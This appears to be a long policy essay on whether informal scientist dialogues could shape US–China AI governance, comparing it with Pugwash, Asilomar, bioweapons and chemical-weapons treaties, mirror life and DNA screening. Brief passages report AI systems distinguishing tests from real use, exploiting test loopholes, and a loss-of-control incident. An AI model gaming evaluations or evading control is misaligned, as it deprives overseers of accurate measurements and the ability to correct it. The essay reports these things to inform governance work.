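Joint statements, and speeches that resemble them, are poor evidence that scientists passed ideas to their governments, because the ideas are too general. Many people who have never heard of IDAIS believe that humans should stay in control of AI. A peculiar detail, such as the sealed seismic stations that Khrushchev offered Kennedy, would be much easier to trace. The Venice statement contains details of this kind, including early-warning thresholds. If the two governments used similar thresholds to define a reportable incident, and an official draft showed where the definition came from, that would be good evidence that somebody had passed the idea on. The Venice participants also recommended reporting incidents, but this idea is so common in other industries that the channel announced in September is weak evidence of their influence.

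The list of people at the official talks would also be informative, since Shchukin, for example, attended the Moscow meeting and later joined the Soviet delegation. Neither government has published the names of its technical experts on AI. If a regular participant in IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue were advising Bessent or He Lifeng, that would at least show that the unofficial talks had a route into the official ones.

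A change of mind is the hardest thing to document, and the most important. For the ABM Treaty, historians depend largely on what two Americans remembered. The organisers of today's dialogues could ask participants to write down their views on a few specific questions privately before and after each meeting, and keep the answers sealed for twenty years if necessary. To influence policy, a scientist who had changed his mind would also need to have told someone in power. The most convincing evidence would be Beijing or Washington ordering one of its own country's companies not to publish the weights of a successful model because the model had failed a test that Chinese and American scientists had developed together.

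## Whether there is one agreed danger and something definite to limit

Chinese and American scientists can develop a joint test only if they agree on which danger to test for. Limiting that danger also requires an object that an agreement can name, count and check. Either condition can be met without the other, though people often treat them as one when they suppose that Pugwash had an advantage because everyone could see what a hydrogen bomb did. In 1964 American and Soviet scientists disagreed about whether missile defence was dangerous at all, but both sides knew what an interceptor was, and satellites could photograph the sites. With AI, experts could agree that a system might escape human control and still find nothing definite to limit.

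AI also presents several dangers at once. Criminals or terrorists may misuse a model, an unreliable model may cause an accident, people may lose control of a system altogether, and armed forces that rely on AI may escalate a crisis faster than their leaders intended. These dangers need different remedies. Tight security around a model's weights keeps the model from terrorists, but does not help a company that is losing control of it.

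### What experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to set out what is known about these dangers. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit started the series. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025.

The evidence is strongest for harms that have already happened. Criminals use AI to commit fraud, blackmail people and make fake intimate images, although nobody has good figures on how often. Criminal groups and attackers linked to governments also use it to break into computer systems. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Experts still don't know whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

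Biological weapons are a harder case. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. But a novice also needs suitable materials, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much the need for materials still holds people back.

They define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February, before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The attack did not meet their definition, since people regained control, but it makes their judgement less reassuring.

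Hinton and Russell advised on the report, as did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. People who disagree this much could work on one text because it records what is uncertain as well as what is known and does not claim to represent each contributor's views. Their participation therefore shows that they accept a common way of weighing evidence, which is useful, but not that they fear the same danger.

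### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Bengio and colleagues left open whether progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically because AI had begun to speed up AI research. In September 2026, 22 researchers took up the last possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The researchers include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

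Much of the argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that every improvement in them enlarges or speeds up the research workforce. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If *r* is below 1, this growing difficulty outweighs the gains in the workforce, and progress fades. Progress continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

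Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and nobody yet knows whether those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more.

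*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why that last delay matters. In the most extreme forecasts, progress approaches infinite speed at a particular date. Ord finds this harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first generation of systems takes three months to produce and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fit into six months. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, however good each one is. But Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so his result does not rule out such growth.

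Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion. They still want governments to prepare now, because there might be no time once an explosion begins.

The companies hold much of the information that could narrow this dispute. To estimate *r* better, researchers would need to know how a company divides its spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. In 1957 the Pugwash committee could use what its members already knew to work out the effects of fallout. Two dozen AI scientists from rival countries could not do the same for an intelligence explosion unless some brought figures that their employers would probably want to keep secret.

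The paper also describes a danger that rivals do not straightforwardly share. A state that automated its research first might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten or take action to prevent this. An American and a Chinese scientist could fully agree with that passage and still give opposite advice at home, one to slow down and the other to hurry.

### Surveys and dissenters

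Surveys suggest that many researchers take the worst outcomes seriously without thinking them likely. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The survey is three years old, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Even so, it shows a different kind of agreement from that among physicists, who knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city and did not need to estimate the probability.

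In more recent interviews with 25 researchers, those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier companies. They were split on whether regulators should set red lines, although almost all favoured measures that make companies more open. The split is awkward for IDAIS, whose best-known proposal is a set of red lines. A July 2025 workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the same subject. Some observers see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

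The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he took no part in the September paper. His absence proves little on its own, but a government that wanted to ignore the paper could easily find an eminent scientist to quote.

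Some experts have become more worried. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of mind is better evidence than another warning from someone who was always alarmed, because he had argued for this more optimistic view for years.

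So scientists do not agree on a single danger from AI. It is less clear how much this weakens the Pugwash model, because the scientists who discussed missile defence also disagreed, and they met to find out who was right. But they all accepted the underlying danger and disagreed only about whether one weapon made it worse. AI scientists would have to discuss how large the danger is while also discussing what to do about it.

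### Scientific panels and private persuasion

Governments have mostly tried to narrow these disagreements through official assessments. The United Nations now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. A UN advisory body had recommended creating such a panel to report every year on what AI can do, its opportunities and risks, and what remains uncertain.

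The UN panel covers more subjects than Bengio and colleagues, who narrowed their 2026 edition to dangers from the most advanced AI and left subjects such as human rights, fairness and privacy to other assessments, including the UN's. The panel also gives countries without a leading AI company a body they can regard as their own. But because it covers so many subjects, it has less time to study the risk of losing control of AI.

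An assessment can help a private meeting because the participants can start from a text that experts from both countries have already reviewed. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the Chinese scientists in IDAIS, were senior advisers to Bengio's team. The benefit is smaller if one government does not take part. The United States took part in the 2024 interim edition, but the list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition includes China and not the United States.

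Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so that governments with different policies can all accept their findings. The Americans who tried to persuade Millionshchikov in private did make a recommendation, and they could return to it at the next meeting once he had thought of objections. They could also admit things that no panel would publish, as Rathjens did when he said his own government had overreacted.

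A panel is also slow. Its evidence has to be published, pass review and withstand comments from dozens of governments and companies. When Bengio and colleagues published, their evidence was already at least two months old, and new models come out more often than new editions of the report. A meeting can discuss an accident from the previous week if someone there knows what happened.

### What rivals could work on together

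Two papers from 2025 address different questions about which subjects scientists from rival countries could usefully discuss.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for work that rivals could safely share. They considered four risks for each of four kinds of cooperation. The work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in a jointly built system.

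They favour two of the four areas. The first is research on verification, or ways to confirm claims about an AI system or a data centre. This research seldom makes a model more capable, because it tests a statement that one side has already made. The second is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights. These reveal little because they mostly contain what both sides already know.

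They consider the other two areas harder, though still worth attempting. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, could serve dangerous projects as well as safe ones. Joint evaluations can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its answers, and a rival's developers could use such a technique just as well as its safety testers. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks may also require knowledge of a country's own defences.

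The safer areas have risks too. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees how the building is protected. A country that helps to design a verification device could secretly build in a way to cheat it, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The Cold War offers precedents for sharing only what is necessary. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon. The later Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

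The four ratings are the judgement of the 20 or so people who signed the paper, several of whom work for organisations that promote such dialogues. The signatories did not estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do, and a subject can be safe to discuss because it doesn't matter much.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked instead for subjects on which the two countries already have similar views. They read 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

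Overlap was strong on two risks, namely that users know too little about the systems they use and that the systems are unreliable. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of interested parties. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing, outside audits and licensing. The subjects with weak overlap, which Siddiqui and colleagues set aside as less promising, included privacy, legal liability, risk assessments and controls on inputs such as data and computing power.

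The strongest agreement therefore concerns ordinary product quality rather than catastrophic risk. The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities hides a difference in what is being tested. The test in American documents is whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than an internet search does. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses every question about nerve gas would pass a test for forbidden content, but an American evaluator would also want to know what it could do once somebody had removed the refusals.

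The findings have aged quickly because Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis in June 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. They did not measure how consistently different readers would sort the passages. They also warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, but Bucknall and colleagues think this kind of cooperation is the most likely to give away secrets. Verifying computing power is among the safer subjects, but the overlap on controlling computing power is weak. A subject that is both safe and agreed, such as a common definition of an incident, would help the two governments run their new channel, but it would not limit anything.

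### Three things an agreement could limit

People have proposed many limits on AI. Three of them come up repeatedly and differ in instructive ways.

| Candidate limit | Clarity of the definition | How a rival could check | Easiest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides whether to launch nuclear weapons | Clear for the final decision, vague for the warnings and advice before it | Hardly at all, since the systems are among a state's best-kept secrets | Keep a human who approves whatever the system recommends |
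| A ceiling on the computing power used to train a model | Very clear, because it is a number | Partly, by counting chips and inspecting data centres | Use better methods, or more computing power after training |
| A ban on agreed dangerous capabilities | Rough, until experts choose the tests and the pass marks | By testing the model, which requires access to it | Never release the model, or test it badly |

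The first limit, keeping a human in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, already exists as a statement by the American and Chinese presidents, though its wording causes problems. Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much wider promise. The lack of verification matters less than for other limits, because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. But a state that feared a surprise attack on its leaders would have a reason to automate its retaliation, and its rivals might never find out.

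A ceiling on training is much easier to express. Biden's order required developers to report any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text the model learns from. A model with a trillion parameters that learned from 20 trillion fragments would need 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just over the threshold.

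This work would take 30,000 advanced chips nearly four months if each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A building with that many chips uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide, but an observer outside could not tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Bucknall and colleagues say the methods for checking how people use such chips are still at an early stage, and any device attached to the chips would have to resist tampering.

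The number also loses its meaning over time. If better methods let developers reach the same performance with a third of the computing power each year, then after two years the model in the example would need only a ninth as much, about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well below the threshold. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but then it would apply to more and more companies. Bengio and colleagues add that recent improvements have increasingly come from work done after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A ceiling on initial training would not limit either.

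Limits on dangerous capabilities come closest to addressing what people fear, and a better algorithm does not make them obsolete. But a test can show that a model has a capability much more convincingly than it can show that the model lacks it. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. Developers also use their newest systems internally first, so a foreign government, or even their own, may not know there is anything to test.

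A further idea, prompted by the September paper, is to limit the pace of development. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how fast capabilities may grow and monitoring high-stakes experiments so that somebody can halt them. This addresses an intelligence explosion directly, but no two governments share a unit for measuring the growth of capabilities. Chan and colleagues would therefore begin by requiring companies to report figures such as the share of research done by AI systems. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists independent evaluators and compulsory incident reports among their other requests. These measures would make a later limit easier to write, much as governments had to know how many missiles existed before they could agree on how many to allow.

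A ceiling on computing power is most like the ABM Treaty. It sets a number, and it applies to large installations that a few organisations own and that satellites and inspectors can find. Human control of nuclear launch is also like the treaty in that governments own the systems and restraint serves each side's interest, but it gives inspectors nothing to count.

The resemblance to the treaty is still only partial. Interceptors had one purpose, and building more gave the other side a reason to add missiles. Chips also serve hospitals and banks, and a country that trains a larger model may gain a real advantage. Soviet leaders in 1972 gave up a defence that was not going well, whereas a government that accepted a ceiling on training would give up something it believes will work.

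Scientists could still start on the technical part before either government wants a limit. If engineers from both countries found a way to tell a training run from ordinary use without revealing what the model had learned, that would resemble the sealed seismic stations proposed in 1962. The governments would then have to agree on how much training to allow. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a similar number, the inspections allowed per year.

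## How scientists' agreements have fared in biotechnology

Biologists faced an even harder inspection problem than the physicists who argued about seismic stations. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Thousands of university laboratories, hospitals and companies work with microbes, so no small group of experts or officials controls the field. Biotechnology is therefore a good test of whether scientists can limit a technology that has already spread. They have tried to set limits on biological and chemical weapons, genetic engineering in the 1970s, mirror life, and the sale of synthetic DNA.

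### Pugwash and the ban on biological weapons

Pugwash took up germ warfare because of the Korean War. China and North Korea had accused the United Nations forces of using it, and no international body could investigate. The fullest account of what followed is Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998). Perry Robinson, a British chemist, had taken part in the work for about thirty years, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

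In August 1959, 26 people met in the village of Pugwash for what was reportedly the first East-West scientific conference on biological and chemical weapons since the Cold War began. Some were surprisingly open. Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist who had long worked on his country's preparations for chemical warfare, estimated the lethal dose of a new class of nerve gas. Western governments were still keeping even the chemical identity of these gases secret. The participants asked all states to renounce the use of biological and chemical weapons and to end official secrecy over the relevant research. They also warned that inspection "seems incomparably more difficult" for these weapons than for nuclear ones.

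In 1962 a Pugwash working group concluded that the procedures envisaged for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological and chemical ones. Perry Robinson thinks physicists tended towards such tidy, two-sided solutions. Pugwash set up a separate study group on biological warfare in 1964, partly so that biologists could discuss the subject without physicists dominating. Over the next five years, 64 people from 16 countries attended its meetings. The group wanted to test whether inspectors could check a biological laboratory, and the new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran trial inspections in several European countries.

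The American biologist Matthew Meselson was a leading member of the group. In 1963 Paul Doty, who chaired the Soviet-American talks on missile defence, had suggested that Meselson spend the summer at the American government's arms control agency, where he chose to study biological weapons. In May 1967 Meselson and his Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia. According to Perry Robinson, Meselson introduced Kissinger there to serious arms-control thinking about biological weapons.

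Two years later Kissinger was national security adviser, and according to The Nation, Meselson advised President Nixon through him. In November 1969 Nixon ended the American programme to develop offensive biological weapons, and a few months later he extended the decision to toxins. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes the extension to Meselson alone, but this claim comes from the introduction to an interview with him, so it may overstate his role.

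Meselson presented his case to officials as a matter of national security, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson*. The Pugwash biologists had concluded in 1964 that developing these weapons would increase the number of countries able to kill on a massive scale. A country with a large nuclear arsenal has little to gain from that. Like the argument against missile defence, this argument did not depend on trusting the other side.

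Nixon's government also thought the biological weapons he was giving up had little military use, so it is uncertain how much Meselson changed the decision. Still, it is clearer here than in most of the nuclear cases how a scientist's argument reached a president.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention came from a British proposal to ban biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons for later. The United States was using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, so it would not have accepted a ban on both. SIPRI opposed separating the two because it feared that governments would appear to condone chemical warfare. If governments had followed its advice, they might have had no treaty in 1972.

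The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal too, until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed both a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification, according to CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors.

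Perry Robinson asks whether the convention would have come about without contacts between scientists such as Meselson and officials such as Kissinger. He calls his conclusions tentative, partly because Pugwash's confidentiality rule still concealed who had said what.

### Soviet scientists who argued for weapons

At about the time Nixon ended the American programme, the Soviet government decided to expand its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the Soviet programme as by far the largest ever undertaken. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain the decision and gives a large part in it to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov.

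Ovchinnikov had the kind of access that made scientists valuable to Pugwash. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. A former student recalled that he impressed Leonid Brezhnev with his imagination and knowledge. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum urging it to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. The account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the Soviet biological weapons programme, who had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends at the Academy.

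Ovchinnikov's motive may have been to rescue Soviet biology. The government had been hostile to genetics for decades, and the field had fallen far behind the West. He supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure he said this, but several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons, and that he wanted political power and money for the scientists he favoured.

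This is a serious problem for the Pugwash model. A respected scientist took a technical argument to his country's leaders in private, appealed to their interests and apparently helped to change policy. Soviet physicists are supposed to have helped bring about the ABM Treaty in the same way, but here the result was an arms programme. Access to leaders makes a scientist's advice more effective whether it favours arms control or new weapons. A biologist who wants funding may also find his government more interested in a new weapon than in a new treaty.

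Ovchinnikov had help. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff made the decision, and that its main advocate there was Yefim Smirnov, the general who had directed the existing programme since the 1950s. Some officials considered that programme ineffective, so Smirnov had his own reasons to welcome a new technology. The evidence about who persuaded whom is thin, because the official documents remain secret and the scientists who have talked were not cleared to know about decisions at that level.

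A secret order in 1971 established Biopreparat, the civilian part of the new programme. CISSM dates the leadership's approval to the end of that year, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. The programme then continued for 20 years. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that Soviet leaders were still debating how to cover up the programme in the last years of the Cold War, after Pasechnik had defected and begun to reveal details. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop.

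The lack of inspections allowed the Soviet Union to cheat on the treaty, and made it easier for Soviet officials to believe, or claim, that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB told scientists in the weapons laboratories that the United States still had an offensive programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to American laboratories that were switching from weapons to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The tour was unlikely to reassure a suspicious visitor, because the Americans had arranged it and he could not choose where to go.

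Meselson later investigated the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. He used weather records and interviews with families to show that the bacteria had escaped from a weapons facility. This was good detective work, but it could not replace an inspectorate, because it dealt with a single accident years after it happened.

The convention still has no inspectors. In a speech to the United Nations, President Trump proposed using AI to verify it. The Trench's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC* noted that this could mark a change after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Trump spoke about the subject for less than two minutes and said little of substance.

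### Chemical weapons and the companies

Pugwash had more success with inspections in the chemical industry. Between 1974 and 1992 its study group on chemical weapons met 25 times, and 312 people from 38 countries attended. They had to work out how an inspector could confirm that a factory was not making nerve gas without learning its commercial secrets. Anyone who wants to inspect AI companies would face a similar problem.

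The Pugwash group worked with Shell, Bayer and other chemical companies, and its members made trial visits to plants in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and East Germany between 1977 and 1987. Chemical executives learned what a treaty would require of them several years before governments asked them to join the negotiations. Governments later ran national trial inspections, and the group helped compare the results.

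The group also studied thiodiglycol, a chemical that textile firms use as a solvent and that Iraq had bought to make mustard gas. Members traced who normally produced and consumed it, which let them judge which ways of detecting a diversion would work. Perry Robinson says the study had "concrete influence" on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. An effect this specific is good evidence of influence, though he was closely involved in the work.

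Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and opened it for signature the next year. It bans chemical weapons, requires states to pass laws against them, and gives an international agency in The Hague the power to inspect private factories. That agency has confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. The convention has not ended chemical attacks. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but inspectors could at least investigate and assign blame.

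By the end of the negotiations, government officials outnumbered the group's more traditional participants. Perry Robinson thinks industry might have become involved without Pugwash, but probably more slowly and with more conflict. If he is right, Pugwash itself is the best precedent for a dialogue that includes companies. But those companies had an easier choice than AI developers do, because the convention banned weapons they mostly did not sell and let them keep selling solvents and pesticides.

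### Asilomar in 1975

The biologists who met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, wanted to limit their own experiments. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people.

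The year before the Asilomar conference, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg made three recommendations. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee asked scientists to pause the most dangerous experiments, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a safety advisory committee, and researchers to hold an international conference. All three happened. The pause was voluntary, but few laboratories could do such experiments, and most of the people involved knew one another.

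The conference had 155 participants, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions elsewhere and 21 from the news media. Other counts differ by a few people. A small Soviet delegation attended, but nobody came from China.

Participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the laboratory contained the organisms adequately, with stricter containment for experiments that might be more dangerous. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, such as bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Several people spent their free time at the conference designing such bacteria. The solution was clever because it turned an argument about whether to permit the research into a technical problem that biologists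 knew how to work on.

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, heckled, saying that nobody could measure the risks, and wanted research to continue unhindered. But as WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* reports, lawyers at the meeting warned that if scientists did not take the lead, others who knew less and had less sympathy for the research would step in. The participants debated a draft section by section and voted by a show of hands. The principle of containment won almost unanimous support.

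The agreement became enforceable in 1976, when the NIH issued guidelines based on it. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes the guidelines as a result of the conference. Universities that took NIH money for this research had to follow them or risk losing their grants. Private companies did not have to, although many said they would. The NIH relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

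Susan Wright, a historian of the period, thinks the conference had less influence than this account suggests. In an email quoted in *Spineless again*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now, she writes that the NIH had already decided to develop voluntary controls and that the conference was designed to support this decision. On her account, scientists helped to write rules that were coming anyway. But the details still mattered, and officials could hardly have worked out the containment levels without scientists.

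Critics have also objected that the conference gave the wider public no part in deciding which risks were acceptable, even though people living near a laboratory would have shared them. Almost everyone there was a scientist or a journalist, apart from a few lawyers. Despite the scientists' agreement, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of this research at Harvard in 1976 and asked a panel of residents to review it.

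The conference also did not cover biological weapons. "We didn't discuss biological warfare," Berg said many years later (quoted in Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). His fellow organiser David Baltimore admitted that they had believed, somewhat naively, that everyone was keeping to the 1972 treaty. Some of the Soviet visitors had links to the secret Soviet weapons programme. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that three Soviet scientists attended and hid those links. Participants could agree on accidents partly because they avoided biological weapons, the subject on which their governments were rivals.

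The Asilomar meeting also left out money. The historian of science Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, people would have seen the scientists' self-regulation as a way to get rich quickly. Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit the technique, was founded the year after the meeting. Asilomar took place just before commercial interests became strong, and it might not have succeeded much later.

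### The anniversary meeting in 2025

The "Spirit of Asilomar" meeting, held at the same place in February 2025, tried to correct some of these omissions. The participants, about 300 people from six continents, included social scientists, activists, artists, members of Indigenous groups and researchers from China. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement.

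Cobb, who attended the anniversary meeting, contrasts its results with those of 1975. The 1975 meeting had one limited aim that participants could settle by a vote. The anniversary meeting had no single priority and produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Two entreaties on the use of biotechnology in conservation merely set out the arguments on each side and expressed the hope that people could overcome their differences by working together.

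A broad meeting can find subjects that a narrow one would miss, which was much of the purpose of this one, but breadth did not guarantee it. Cobb notes that nobody debated the genetic modification of human embryos, and that there was little talk of experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had wanted to discuss these.

### Mirror life

Participants did discuss some subjects in detail, including mirror life. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because they are hard for the body's enzymes to break down.

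A whole bacterium built from such molecules could be very dangerous for the same reason. The immune system has to cut up a microbe's proteins to recognise many infections, and its enzymes might not fit mirror-image proteins. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it either. It might struggle to find food, since many nutrients would have the wrong form for it, but it could live on nutrients that have no mirror image.

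In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal Science. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. They recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They did not object to research on mirror-image drugs. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, so there was time to act before anyone built one.

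The warning about mirror bacteria came unusually early. At Asilomar, biologists paused experiments they already knew how to do, whereas these scientists were giving up a distant goal. Few people would lose money, because no company sells mirror bacteria, and researchers who changed direction could still work on ordinary synthetic cells. A government also could not easily use the danger the scientists described against an enemy, since a microbe that no immune system could fight would threaten the attacker's own population as well.

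Discussion of mirror life continued in 2025 at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. At Asilomar, the working group on synthetic cells discussed whether to choose a ban or responsible use, who should decide, and how anyone could enforce the decision. One of the resulting entreaties rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable.

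The hardest disagreement is over how early to stop on the path to a mirror bacterium. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help chemists produce drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. If scientists stop just before the last step, someone less careful may be able to take it quickly. Stopping much earlier would mean giving up useful medicines, which gives companies working on them a reason to object.

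Funders have considerable power here because the research would be so long and expensive that a laboratory could hardly do it without a large grant. But if an American foundation refuses to fund it, a ministry or company elsewhere still can, and Chinese laboratories do some of the leading work on mirror-image molecules. So far the restraint has required little sacrifice. It will be harder to maintain if mirror-image drugs become profitable, or if a government starts to suspect that a rival is continuing in secret.

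### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers no longer need a sample of an organism to obtain its genes. They can send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A customer could in principle order part of a dangerous virus this way, so many companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These companies are a natural place to apply controls because there are far fewer of them than laboratories.

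In 2009 several of the largest producers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common rules for screening. Scientists had been warning about the risk for some years, and the companies did not want their products to cause a disaster. The American government issued guidance in 2010, but it was also voluntary. The consortium could expel a member that ignored its rules, but the company could still sell DNA.

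Screening costs money because an expert must review suspicious orders, and a customer who has to wait may go to a less careful competitor. An AI company that delays a release faces the same pressure, but a company that screens orders gives up much less, because nearly all of them are harmless and can still be filled.

The American government tried to solve this problem through its research grants. In 2024 the White House issued rules requiring scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. A company that refused would lose many of its best customers, so the government could influence the whole market without passing a law. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. A new administration can quickly add such conditions to grants or suspend the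 ones it inherits.

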